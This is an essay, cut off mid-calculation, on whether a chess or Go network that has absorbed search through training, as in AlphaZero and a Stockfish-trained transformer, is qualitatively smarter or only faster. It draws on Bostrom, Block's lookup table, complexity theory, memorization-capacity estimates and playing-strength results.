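# Whether a network that has absorbed a search is smarter or only faster

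## Speed, quality and search that has been trained into a network

AlphaZero is a program that plays chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) at a superhuman level. DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, presented it in 2017. It combines a neural network with a search, which tries out possible continuations and compares where they lead before choosing a move. During training the network learns to reproduce what the search finds, so after enough games it can supply a good move at once. An engineer can then switch the search off and let the network play alone. A network playing without search is called a raw network.

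The raw network's speed depends on a large amount of computation done beforehand. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games from which AlphaZero learned. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, put the training time for chess at about nine hours, so a single chip would have needed about five years to generate the games. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a different network, which also plays without searching, on evaluations from Stockfish, a leading chess engine. Stockfish would have had to run continuously for 8,864 days to produce them.

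A network trained to reproduce a search's answers may only deliver those answers more quickly. Or it may have learned concepts during training that the search never had, and that make its judgement qualitatively better.

### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a well-known contrast between faster and better in kind in *Superintelligence* (2014). He used "superintelligence" for an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in nearly every domain, and he distinguished three forms of it. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) quotes his definitions. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, far exceeds that of any current cognitive system.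 A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter".

The definition of the quality form is close to circular, and Bostrom's comparisons tell the reader more. According to *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, he had in mind the difference between humans and other animals, or between people with and without a particular cognitive capability. A mind of higher quality could carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot. The guide adds a homelier comparison: a baker can improve by baking a cake faster, by baking more cakes or by baking better ones. (Bostrom also held that each form could in time bring about the others, so that they differ in direct but not in indirect reach.)

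AlphaZero is not a superintelligence in this sense. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for systems with superhuman abilities across virtually all domains, and excludes AlphaGo, AlphaZero's forerunner, because it excels in only one. The distinction between speed and quality can still apply within one domain, but Bostrom compares a machine with a human mind, whereas the question here is how the raw network compares with the search that trained it. Beating people is little evidence on that question by itself, because a network could beat every human player and contain nothing that the search had not supplied. Even a network weaker than a good club player could hold a concept that its search lacked.

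### Search, policy and value in one chess position

A standard position from the Ruy Lopez, a chess opening, helps define the terms. It arises after three moves on each side (1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5 a6). White's bishop on b5 attacks the black knight on c6, which guards Black's pawn on e5. Black has just advanced a pawn to a6 to attack the bishop. White can retreat the bishop or take the knight.

White seems to win a pawn by taking the knight. Black recaptures with the pawn from d7, and White's knight can then take the unguarded pawn on e5. But the recapture has also opened a path for Black's queen, which moves to d4 and attacks both the white knight and the pawn on e4. White saves the knight, Black takes the pawn, and material is level again. If White castles before taking on e5, however, the queen can no longer safely capture on e4, because a white rook would move to e1 and pin it against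 the king. Search means following such lines and comparing the positions they lead to. Experienced players do not need to search here, because they already know this trick and when it fails.

AlphaZero's network takes a position and produces two outputs, a policy and a value. The policy is a probability for each legal move. The value is an estimate of the expected result, where −1 is a loss, 0 is a draw and +1 is a win. In the Ruy Lopez position, a sensible policy would divide most of its probability between the retreat and the capture and leave very little for a pointless rook move.

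Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) uses these outputs to choose a move. It runs repeated simulations, each of which follows a line of moves from the current position to the edge of the tree explored so far, where the network supplies a policy and a value. The search favours moves with a high policy probability, which keeps it away from hopeless moves, and moves with few visits from earlier simulations, which keeps it from settling on one move too early. It also favours moves with a high average value in the simulations that have passed through them. After the simulations, the program plays the most visited move or draws one at random in proportion to the visits.

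Silver and colleagues report that in the 2017 matches AlphaZero searched about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, and had one minute for each move. It therefore searched nearly five million positions per move, while a raw network that plays the move with the highest policy probability evaluates only one.

### The AlphaZero training loop

AlphaZero begins with a network with random settings and no knowledge of chess beyond the rules. It plays against itself, and for every move it runs MCTS guided by the current network. Training adjusts the network's policy towards the share of visits that each move received in the search, and its value towards the final result of the game. The adjusted network then guides the search in new games, and the better-guided search yields better training targets. Silver and colleagues ran this cycle for 700,000 training steps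 of 4,096 positions each.

Some invented figures show what one adjustment does. Suppose that in the Ruy Lopez position the policy gives 0.50 to the bishop's retreat, 0.40 to the capture and 0.10 to one other move, and that out of 1,000 simulations 700 go to the retreat, 250 to the capture and 50 to the other move. The new target is 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. Training moves the network towards it by reducing the quantity

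l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

in which z is the result of the game, v the network's value, π the list of visit shares, p the policy and θ the network's parameters; the constant c sets the strength of a penalty on large parameters. The first term shrinks as the value approaches the result. The second shrinks as the policy approaches the visit shares, in the invented case from 0.83 to a minimum of about 0.75.

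Apart from the penalty on large parameters, the formula scores only the network's outputs. A memory of similar positions, a general understanding of double attacks, or a short calculation inside the network would each reduce the loss. We therefore cannot tell from the training procedure alone which of these it has produced.

Researchers usually state the resulting strength in Elo, a rating scale on which the difference between two players predicts their average score. A player with a lead of D points should score 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) per game, counting a draw as half a point. That is 50% for equal ratings, 76% for a lead of 200 points and 91% for 400. Silver and colleagues played AlphaZero, with its search running, against Stockfish in 100 games from this Ruy Lopez position. As White it won 27, drew 22 and lost one; as Black it won six and drew 44. Its score of 66 points out of 100 corresponds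 to a lead of about 115 Elo. Such figures need care because frequent draws compress the scale at the top level of chess, and a rating has meaning only within the pool of opponents that produced it. For the second reason, Ruoss and colleagues warn against comparing ratings from their own tournament with ratings from the public chess site Lichess.

### Distillation and amortized search

Distillation means training one system, the student, to reproduce the output of a stronger or slower system, the teacher. For the network that learned from Stockfish, the teacher stays the same throughout training. AlphaZero's teacher is the network and the search together, so it gets stronger whenever the student does. DeepMind (2017) wrote that AlphaGo Zero, an earlier Go program with the same arrangement, "becomes its own teacher". A teacher that improves during training affects what the finished network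 can contain. Late in training, AlphaZero's targets come from searches guided by a network that has already absorbed the results of many earlier rounds, so no single search from the starting point corresponds to them.

The word "amortized" comes from finance, where to amortize a cost is to spread it over a period. Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013), in *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, used it for a way of doing probabilistic inference, which means working out likely explanations from observations. Their algorithms do computation in advance so that they can answer a wide range of later questions quickly. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, applied the idea to human thought. They pointed out that most inference algorithms are memoryless, so answering the same question twice takes as much computation as answering two different ones. They proposed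 that people keep earlier inferences and combine them to answer new questions.

Their experiment concerned an imaginary army whose officers an enemy was trying to bribe. An officer defected with probability 0.7 if his superior had defected and 0.3 if the superior had stayed loyal. Participants answered an easier question about a middle-ranking officer, given the conduct of his two subordinates, and a harder one about the general at the top. The answer to the easier question could serve as a step towards the harder one. Among participants who met the easier question first, their answers to it helped to predict their answers to the harder one, with a correlation of 0.28. There was no significant correlation among those who met the questions in the opposite order. In a second experiment, with timed responses, participants were faster when the easier question came first. The correlation is weak,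 but people seem to have reused part of an answer in a new problem, so amortization in this original sense covers more than looking up a finished result.

In chess, the searches used for training and the adjustment of the network to them are done once. After that, the raw network needs very little computation for each move. For a single position, an ordinary search would take far less computation than training a network. Training saves computation only over many positions, and only if they are of a kind the training has prepared the network for. The learned shortcut may also be imperfect. Stuhlmüller and colleagues dealt with that by using their learned shortcuts to make proposals, which a slower sampling procedure then accepted or rejected. Similarly, AlphaZero in match play uses its network to propose moves and its search to check them, while a raw network proposes moves without that check.

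*Superintelligence 5* gives an everyday parallel, though for a different purpose. When someone steals chewing gum from a Target store, an employee can react as fast as any individual by following procedures that the company may have spent months or years working out. An employee who understands the purpose of a procedure can improvise when a theft takes an unforeseen form, but one who knows it only by rote may fail.

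### Three accounts of what the network contains

On the stored-answers view, the network reproduces the results of past searches on the same or similar cases. It can't rely on a literal table of positions, because chess has so many that almost every new game soon reaches boards absent from the training data. Ruoss and colleagues call memorization "futile" in chess for this reason. In the serious version of the view, the network has condensed an enormous number of search results into something like a weighted comparison with similar earlier cases.

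According to the new-concepts view, the network has formed general internal features that give good answers in positions no search has covered. One such feature might activate when a queen can attack two undefended pieces at once. It would activate both when the queen reaches d4 in the Ruy Lopez and when there is a fork in an endgame with other pieces on other squares.

The network may also run a small search of its own, computing future moves within one pass from input to output. This is called learned look-ahead. In the example, some layers would represent the white knight's capture on e5, later layers would represent the queen's reply, and the network would then rate the capture lower. A network has a fixed number of layers, 16 in the largest model of Ruoss and colleagues, so such a search can take only a few successive steps and must be tiny compared with AlphaZero's, which examines millions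 of positions for a move.

The Ruy Lopez position does not help to choose among these accounts, because all three predict a good move there. Human players have reached it in more than 100,000 recorded games, and AlphaZero often played the opening during its training. Their predictions differ in harder cases. An unfamiliar position is one of a kind that was absent from the training data. A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a given piece of information from a network's internal activity.

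| Account | Play without search | Unfamiliar positions | Internal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored answers | Strong in common types of position; errors where one small detail reverses the usual verdict | Strength falls steeply with distance from the training data | Positions group by outward resemblance; few features recur across different types |
| New concepts | Strong where general judgement decides; errors where only exact calculation helps | Strength falls slowly, as long as the concepts still apply | Probes find general features, and altering one changes the move in the expected direction |
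| Learned look-ahead | Strong in short forced sequences; errors once a sequence exceeds a certain length | Short calculations stay sound while the rules stay the same | Activity carries information about later moves, and disturbing it spoils the choice of the first |

Overall playing strength is the least useful evidence, because a network with a large enough store of answers could earn the same rating as one with a good set of concepts. The kinds of errors a network makes are more informative. A network that rejects the capture on e5 both before and after White castles is relying on resemblance between positions. A network that gets both cases right has taken the rook's path to e1 into account, though perhaps only because both cases are common in its data.

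Testing a network on unfamiliar positions can help show whether it does more than recall patterns from training, but it is hard to be sure that a position is unfamiliar in the relevant way. A board that looks bizarre to a person may consist of local patterns that appeared thousands of times in training. Researchers can also use probes to look for information in the network's internal activity, but a probe can find information that the network never uses to choose its move. Experiments that alter the activity and observe the effect on the move therefore provide stronger evidence than probes alone.

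The accounts are also compatible. A single network might play openings from something close to memory, judge quiet middlegames by general features and calculate short exchanges of pieces. The practical question is then how much of its strength comes from each method, and in which positions.

### What "qualitatively superior" can mean

To call the network qualitatively superior to the search can mean three things, which need separate evidence.

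The *same-answers claim* is that the network gives the same answers as the search, only sooner. This corresponds to Bostrom's speed form, and it would hardly count as superiority in kind. To test the claim, one only has to measure how closely the raw network's moves and strength match those of the search it was trained on.

The *new-representations claim* is that the network has formed general internal features that the search did not have. This is too easy to satisfy if the comparison is with the bare search procedure. MCTS counts visits and averages values but does not represent forks or safe kings, so any useful feature in AlphaZero's network would be new. The claim becomes interesting when the features work outside the cases that produced them, and more so when human players lack them as well.

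The *new-answers claim* is that the network gives answers that the original search could not reach in any feasible time. Whether this is true depends largely on which search counts as the original. MCTS guided by an untrained network plays weakly, and a trained network could easily surpass it. But MCTS guided by the trained network usually chooses better moves than the network alone, so the claim will generally fail by that standard. For a network that learned from Stockfish, the natural standard is Stockfish itself with more time to search.

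Either the new-representations claim or the new-answers claim can be true without the other. A network might form elegant general features and use them only to reach the same conclusions as its teacher. It might also go beyond the original search without any concept that a person would recognise, because each round of training built on the one before. Since chess is finite, a search with unlimited time would find a best move in every position, and no network could improve on it. The new-answers claim therefore always assumes a time limit. If a network finds better moves than a search can find in one minute, the search might still find moves just as good in a thousand years, and the network's advantage would then be speed.

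## What can be argued without experiments

### Block's lookup table

A lookup table is a stored list of questions and their answers. A chess program with such a table would find the current position and play the move listed beside it. If the table covered every position correctly, the program would never make a mistake. It would also be the purest example of the stored-answers view, so it matters what we could conclude from its perfect play. Philosophers of mind have argued over such tables for decades, though mostly about conversation rather than chess.

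In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block (1981) imagined a machine that could hold a sensible typed conversation for an hour. English has a finite number of words, so only a finite number of conversations fit into an hour of typing. A large team of programmers writes out every conversation in which one party replies sensibly throughout. When a person types a sentence, the machine picks at random one of the recorded conversations that begin with it and types that conversation's second sentence. After each further remark, it picks from the recordings that match the whole exchange so far and types the next sentence. The machine would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine's typed answers from a person's, but Block held that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He concluded that whether behaviour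 is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a doctrine he called psychologism.

In another of Block's examples, Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once, with Black against one and White against the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves into the other game, so the two are playing each other. Jones seems to play as well as they do, but his play is no evidence that he is good at chess. According to Block, performance misleads us about a system's intelligence to the degree that it echoes the intelligence of another system.

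A raw network is trained by search, but in a position that no search has examined, it has no worked-out answer to repeat. In this it differs from Jones, who needs the grandmasters at their boards while he plays, and from Block's machine, which needs a programmer to have written down the very conversation it is having. Block's charge therefore applies to the network in positions from its training data, and in new positions only so far as the network treats them as near copies of old ones. Experiments are needed to measure how far it does so.

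Hanoch Ben-Yami disputes Block's conclusion in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, arguing that the machine's fault lies in its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. If so, we could recognise a lookup table from its behaviour. That may be right for conversation, but it does not hold for perfect chess. A complete table and a perfect reasoner would both play a best move in every position, so no number of games would tell them apart.

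### Replies from size and compression

The obvious objection to Block's machine is that nobody could build it. By his own estimate, if there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words and an hour's conversation takes about 100 of them, the machine needs 10^1500 recordings, far more than there are particles in the universe. Block replied that he was attacking a definition of intelligence, and that a counterexample to a definition only has to be logically possible. This is a fair defence of his argument, but size matters for real systems such as chess networks. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) points out that someone with enough memory can reduce computation to a minimum. A system with far too little memory to store the answers has to compute something.

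Scott Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, describes how critics used this point against John Searle. Searle's Chinese Room is a thought experiment meant to show that a program could pass the Turing test without understanding anything. The critics replied that Searle had encouraged his readers to picture something like a giant lookup table. They argued that to explain how a compact, efficient program could pass the same test, we would have to suppose that it represented abstract concepts and could learn and reason. On this view, a small program would have a mind because it was small, while a table of exponential size that gave identical answers would have none. Aaronson finds this reply extremely interesting but declines to endorse it. He argues more narrowly that anyone who says machines cannot pass the test has to argue about the resources they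 would need, since a finite table shows that the task is computable.

The new-concepts view needs only the weaker inference, from compactness to general knowledge of chess, so we don't have to decide whether a chess network has a mind. But Block had an answer to the weaker inference too. He expected engineers to find many tricks that would reduce the memory load "without making the machine any smarter". He suggested a hybrid that combined a fairly small stock of recorded conversations with tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, a program that reacted to keywords such as "father". A chess hybrid might store a great many openings and typical positions, and otherwise follow cues such as "take any undefended piece". It would be compact and play tolerably well, but it would have little that we would want to call a concept.

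Another proposal builds efficiency into the definition of intelligence. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence research, wrote that the task of intelligence is to avert the exponential explosion of search. Block objected that if a system only has to postpone the explosion until the task is over, a cleverly economised table might count as intelligent. If it has to avoid the explosion altogether, human beings may not qualify, because our methods may also break down on long enough problems. He added that anyone who sets such a condition has already accepted psychologism, since efficiency is a fact about the processing inside. A raw network does well by Newell and Simon's standard, at least while it is playing, because it performs the same amount of computation in a quiet position as in a complicated one.

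### How many labels fit into 270 million parameters

We can roughly calculate how much the largest network that learned from Stockfish could have stored. Ruoss and colleagues trained its 270 million parameters on 15.3 billion labels, each giving Stockfish's estimate of the winning chances after one legal move in one position. They sorted the estimates into 128 bins. Identifying a bin takes at most 7 bits, so the labels contain at most about 107 billion bits.

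The other half of the calculation needs an estimate of how much information a parameter can hold. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this by training small language models on random sequences. A random sequence has no pattern to learn, so any success in predicting it must come from memory. As the sets of sequences grew, the amount a model stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Switching the parameters from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the extra precision was not used for storage. These figures are lower bounds, because the usual training method may not find the best way to store the information.

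At 3.6 bits per parameter, the chess network could store about 0.97 billion bits, and the labels could contain 110 times as much. Other estimates are lower, which makes the mismatch larger. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarizes this result and the 3.6-bit one as a range of 2 to 4 bits. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found only 0.785 bits per parameter in small transformers trained on random labels. Ruoss and colleagues also used transformers. The last row below assumes that every bit of a 32-bit parameter could hold part of a label, which no known training method comes near.

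| Storage per parameter | Capacity of the network | Maximum content of the labels, as a multiple of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 bits (Morris and colleagues) | 0.97 billion bits | 110 |
| 2 bits (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 0.54 billion bits | 198 |
| 0.785 bits (Song and Ye) | 0.21 billion bits | 505 |
| 32 bits (theoretical ceiling) | 8.64 billion bits | 12 |

The network also had little chance to memorize. Allen-Zhu and Li obtained their figure with 1,000 exposures to each fact, while the chess training went through the data only 2.67 times.

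This would rule out a stored copy of the labels on any of the four assumptions if the labels were random, but chess labels are far from random, and 7 bits is only the most that each could contain. The data has about 29 legal moves per position, and when one side is a queen ahead, nearly all of them have similar values. Successive positions in a game differ by a single move, and their labels are usually close too. A compression program would shrink such data a great deal without any understanding of chess.

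A table for playing chess could also leave out most of the labels and store only the best move in each of the 530 million positions. Picking one move out of 29 takes a little under 5 bits, so the table would need 2.6 billion bits, which is less than three times the network's capacity at 3.6 bits per parameter. That capacity comes to 1.8 bits per position, enough to choose among three or four moves. If some crude rule could narrow the choice to that many plausible moves, the network could in principle remember which was best in every position of its training data. This is Block's hybrid again, and it nearly fits in the network. It would do badly in practice because almost every game reaches new positions, where the remembered moves are no use. The novelty of these positions is better evidence against literal memory than the shortage of space.

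Learning theory gives a precise form to the idea that compact rules generalize, and it runs into the same difficulty with related labels. Aaronson explains a theorem by Leslie Valiant about a learner who chooses from a set of H possible rules, one of which is correct, and finds a rule that fits m examples drawn independently at random. If

m ≥ (1/ε) ln(H/δ)

then, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the rule errs on no more than a share ε of future examples from the same source. Short rules are few in number, which makes H small, so the learner needs fewer examples to trust one. A network of 270 million 32-bit parameters can take at most 2^(8.64 billion) forms. If it fitted 15.3 billion independent yes-or-no labels perfectly, the theorem would guarantee an error rate of no more than about 39%, not much better than guessing. But the labels come from only 10 million games. If we count each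 game as one independent example, the guarantee disappears entirely. And since the theorem concerns future examples from the same source, it gives no assurance about unfamiliar positions under any way of counting.

Suppose the network could not have stored its labels. It must then have found regularities in them. Morris and colleagues separate what a model retains about particular examples from what it has learned about the process that generated them, and they call the latter generalization. In that sense, even the beginner's rule of adding up piece values (nine for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop or knight, one for a pawn) is a generalization, because its five numbers help predict billions of labels. A weighted comparison with a few million typical positions would also compress the data. Lack of space rules out a full copy of the labels, but it does not show which kind of shortcut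 the network found.

It is also unclear whether lack of space makes networks generalize. Morris and colleagues found that language models trained on larger sets of ordinary text began to generalize only once they had filled their capacity. They suggest this is because a model with no room left has to share information between examples. Song and Ye found a different pattern in networks learning to divide whole numbers modulo a prime (arithmetic where numbers wrap round, as on a clock). Some of their models had room to memorize every training answer and still got unseen problems right as soon as they got the training problems right. Song and Ye explain this as a race between memorizing the answers and learning the rule. By their fitted formula, memorizing a set of random labels took about 37 passes through the data when the labels filled a tenth of a model's capacity, but about 3,100 when they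 filled half. In the smaller models, the rule for division was quicker to learn than the answers. A network may therefore learn a rule even when it has room to memorize the answers, so we cannot tell from a table of capacities which it did.

### The equivalence argument

One could also accept that the network may contain concepts but argue that it can still add only speed. Chess is finite, so a large enough search can match whatever the network achieves.

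The premise is correct, but the same reasoning would leave Bostrom's category of quality empty. A person with pencil, paper and unlimited patience can carry out the steps of any computer program, so every computer and every possible superintelligence would be only a fast human being. Bostrom's distinction between direct and indirect reach helps to locate the mistake, because two systems with the same indirect reach can still differ in what they can do themselves. AlphaZero is an example. A search guided by a random network plays poor chess, yet it generated training data that led to a strong network. The strong network's play was within the weak search's indirect reach but well outside its direct reach.

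The equivalence is also trivially true if the search can run a copy of the network. Aaronson discusses a similar trick in response to some philosophers' claim that a waterfall can be said to compute anything, even chess moves, if we label its physical states suitably. He replies that an efficient procedure for labelling the states would almost certainly have to solve the chess problem by itself, with no real help from the waterfall. Likewise, if a search matches the network by repeating the network's arithmetic, the arithmetic solves the problem with no real help from the search. The comparison is meaningful only if the search reaches the answer by following lines of play.

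The cost of doing so is enormous. Aaronson puts perfect play on an ordinary board at something like 10^60 computational steps. A computer that performed 10^18 steps a second would need about 3 × 10^34 years. For searches of limited depth, the cost depends on the effective branching factor, the number by which the work multiplies for each further half-move (a move by one player). There are about 30 legal moves in a typical position, but a good search can dismiss many lines without following them, and a factor of 6 is reasonable for a classical method. To look d half-moves ahead then takes about 6^d positions. A computer a thousand times faster can look further by

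ln 1000 / ln 6 ≈ 3.9

half-moves, or about two moves by each player. A million times the speed gives 7.7. Modern engines discard lines more boldly, and with a factor of 2 a thousandfold speed-up would be worth about ten half-moves. In either case the gain in depth grows only with the logarithm of the speed.

The calculation can also be reversed to give the time a search needs to reach a given depth. At Stockfish's 2017 speed of 70 million positions a second, and with a factor of 6, a search would take about 20 months to look 20 half-moves ahead and about 100 million years to look 30 half-moves ahead. If a feature in a network immediately indicates something that a search would find only at such depths, the search could match it in theory but would not have enough time in a game.

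Endgames offer simple cases. Suppose White has a king, a bishop and a pawn on the edge of the board, and Black has only a king. If the bishop cannot control the square where the pawn would become a queen, and the black king has reached that corner, the game is a draw, because White cannot drive the king out. A player who has learned this needs no calculation. A search without the rule scores White as comfortably ahead in material until its lines run into stalemate, repetition or the fifty-move rule. Aaronson gives an example from logic. With only 1,000 holes, 1,001 pigeons obviously cannot each have their own. Given the same problem as a logical formula, standard solving programs try one arrangement after another, and the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of pigeons.

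By a strict definition, the difference is still only one of speed, since both methods finish in a finite time. Aaronson argues that this definition leaves out an important distinction, between polynomial and exponential running time. A gap between n steps and 2n steps may depend on the machine, and the gap between finite and infinite doesn't account for whether anyone could wait for the answer. The gap between polynomial and exponential time falls between these two, and he thinks it deserves philosophers' attention for that reason. He notes that in 2011 mathematicians would say they knew the prime number 2^43,112,609 − 1, but not the next prime above it, although a simple program was certain to find that one eventually. We ordinarily say that people know an answer when they can produce it in a reasonable time.

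For chess, this makes the equivalence argument a matter of degree. If the network's judgement is worth four half-moves of search in every position, a computer a thousand times faster would match it by searching deeper, and "faster" is a fair description of the network. If it is worth thirty half-moves in some positions, no feasible computer would match it that way, and it would be unreasonable to call the network merely faster. The argument from finiteness doesn't show which of these is true.

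### Search that a fixed network cannot absorb

Complexity theory also limits what the network can do. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein (1981), in *Computing a Perfect Strategy for n × n Chess Requires Time Exponential in n*, studied chess on boards of any size, with more pieces on larger boards. They proved that the time needed for perfect play grows exponentially with board size, whatever method a program uses.

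A transformer does a bounded amount of work in one pass, because it processes all parts of the input in parallel through a fixed number of sequential layers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) studied transformers whose number of layers stays fixed and whose internal numbers get only slightly longer as the input grows. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* proves that a circuit with a fixed number of stages can compute anything such a transformer computes in one pass, using simple gates that check whether enough of their inputs are on. The circuit's size grows only polynomially with the input, so its work always fits within polynomial time. Mathematicians have proved that perfect play in chess, generalized to boards of any size, takes more than polynomial time. No single transformer of this kind can therefore play perfectly on boards of every size. An exhaustive search can, given exponential time, so training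 cannot compress that search into one pass.

Real chess has 64 squares, and these theorems set no limits for a board of fixed size. A large enough network could contain the complete table. Aaronson considers the same objection to complexity arguments in general. He answers that growth rates usually do explain what happens at ordinary sizes, and that we should rely on them "until proven otherwise". There is some reason to follow him in the case of chess, because the complete table is as impractical for a network as the complete search is for a computer.

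The limit is easiest to see in a long forced sequence, where each move makes sense only as an answer to the one before. A search can follow the sequence one step at a time until its time runs out, whereas a network runs out of layers. The network could examine many lines in parallel, but their number multiplies with every half-move, just as it does for a search. When Ruoss and colleagues compared networks with the same number of parameters but different numbers of layers, the gains from adding layers levelled off at around 16. A network can escape the limit in positions where a general rule replaces the calculation, as in the bishop endgame. If no such rule exists, or the network has not found it, a search is still necessary.

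The loss that results has a name in research on amortized inference. The amortization gap is the difference in quality between the answers a network gives in one pass and the answers that a separate computation would find for each case. For chess we can write it as

G(T) = average over positions s of [ Q(s, a_T) − Q(s, a_N) ]

where a_T is the move that a search chooses in time T, a_N is the network's move, and Q is the score that a strong player could expect after each. Suppose that over some set of positions the search's moves would lead to an expected score of 0.62 and the network's to 0.57. The gap is then 0.05 points per position.

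The gap depends on T. For a search of a thousandth of a second it may well be negative, meaning that the network plays better. A positive gap may arise because the network is too small, the training was too short, the data is too thin in some types of position, or the position needs more consecutive steps than the network has layers. More data and longer training can reduce the gap except where it comes from the number of layers. The size of the gap alone is weak evidence about whether the network has concepts. A grandmaster also plays worse when moving instantly than with an hour to think, and that doesn't show that grandmasters lack concepts.

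### Skill and intelligence

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) gives a reason not to call even a network with no amortization gap intelligent. Chollet distinguishes skill at a task from the ability to acquire skills. He argues that a developer with unlimited training data or unlimited built-in knowledge can produce any level of skill in a system, which hides how well the system can generalize on its own. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it received and how hard the generalization was.

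AlphaZero does poorly by this measure. Ruoss and colleagues report that its networks were trained on 44 million games. Someone who played ten games a day for fifty years would play 182,500, so AlphaZero had about 240 times the experience of a very devoted human player, and it gained skill at only one game. The finished raw network does even worse because its parameters no longer change, so it acquires no new skills, however well it plays. On Chollet's definition, any intelligence belongs to the training process.

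The best reply accepts Chollet's definition but denies that it answers the question about concepts. Chollet measures how efficiently a system acquired its abilities, whereas the new-concepts view concerns what those abilities now consist of. A concept that took 44 million games to form may still be a good one. Human vision took hundreds of millions of years to evolve, and we do not think less of it for that. Chollet would count this inheritance as prior knowledge, which is reasonable for comparing learners but leaves open the quality of what they have learned. He also claimed only that skill gained through extensive training or built-in knowledge makes generalization hard to see, not that it excludes generalization.

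His distinction does suggest how to look for it. If someone changes the rules of chess slightly, a network with general concepts of the game should need little further training, since most of what it knows would still apply, while a network that relies on stored cases would have to replace most of them. If two networks play ordinary chess equally well, the number of additional games each needs to learn a variant would be evidence of whether it relies more on general concepts or on stored cases.

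## How strong the network is when it plays without search

Engineers can measure the amortization gap in a game program by switching off its search and seeing how much weaker it plays. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind did this by entering AlphaGo Zero's raw network in a tournament of Go programs. The network always played the move with the highest policy probability, while the other programs had five seconds to search for each move.

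AlphaGo Zero's raw network reached 3,055 Elo without search, and the full program reached 5,185. AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, reached 3,144. AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016, reached 3,739. By the Elo formula, the raw network should score about 37% against AlphaGo Fan and 2% against AlphaGo Lee. Against the full AlphaGo Zero, it should score about one point in 200,000 games, which is too rare to check in a real match.

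AlphaGo Fan's search ran on 176 graphics processors. The raw network came close to matching it while evaluating only one position per move, so training had put nearly the strength of that large search into a single evaluation. But the raw network was still 2,130 rating points weaker than the full program, whose search had most recently trained it. The raw network was probably near professional strength, since AlphaGo Fan had beaten a professional, but this is inferred from games between programs.

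AlphaZero's victory over Stockfish in 2017 is indirect evidence of how much search a good network can save. Stockfish examined 875 times as many positions a second. With an effective branching factor of 6, a search that examines 875 times fewer positions loses

ln 875 / ln 6 ≈ 3.8

half-moves of depth. AlphaZero's network had to make up for this by picking better lines to follow and judging the resulting positions more accurately. The count of positions exaggerates the saving, however, because one pass through AlphaZero's network takes far more arithmetic than one of Stockfish's evaluations did at the time. The match also tested the network and the search together, so it gives no figure for the network alone.

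### A network trained on Stockfish's evaluations

Ruoss and colleagues tested how much of a search's strength a network could absorb. They took positions from games that people had played on Lichess in February 2023 and used Stockfish 16 to produce 15.3 billion labels, spending 50 milliseconds on each. Besides the network with 270 million parameters, they trained two smaller ones with 9 million and 136 million. To play, a network predicts Stockfish's estimate for every legal move and chooses the move with the highest prediction.

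In the test set of 1,000 games from the following month, 14.7% of the positions also appeared in the training data, mostly from very early in the game. The researchers left these in because removing them would have made the test unlike ordinary chess. In a second test, of 10,000 Lichess puzzles, only 133 starting positions (1.33%) were repeats. A network solved a puzzle only if it found every move of the solution, and the largest network solved 95.4%. Even if it had remembered the answers to all 133 repeated puzzles, it must have solved 95.3% of the others, so exact repetition explains almost none of its success. Many of the new puzzles may still have resembled positions in the training data.

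The researchers also held a tournament in which each pair of players played 400 games. It included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method. They tested three versions of each program: the policy alone, the value output applied to every legal move, and the full program with 400 simulations per move.

| Player | Method at play time | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
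|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Policy alone | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero | Value of every legal move | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela | Policy alone | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela | Value of every legal move | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Student, 9 million parameters | Rating of every legal move | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Student, 136 million parameters | Rating of every legal move | 2259 | 94.5% |
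| Student, 270 million parameters | Rating of every legal move | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish (the teacher) | 50 milliseconds on each legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish | 1.5 seconds on the whole position | 2935 | 100.0% |

Leela's results show what a small search is worth to a strong network. The difference between the policy alone and the program with 400 simulations is 566 points, so the policy's expected score is

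1 / (1 + 10^(566/400)) ≈ 0.037

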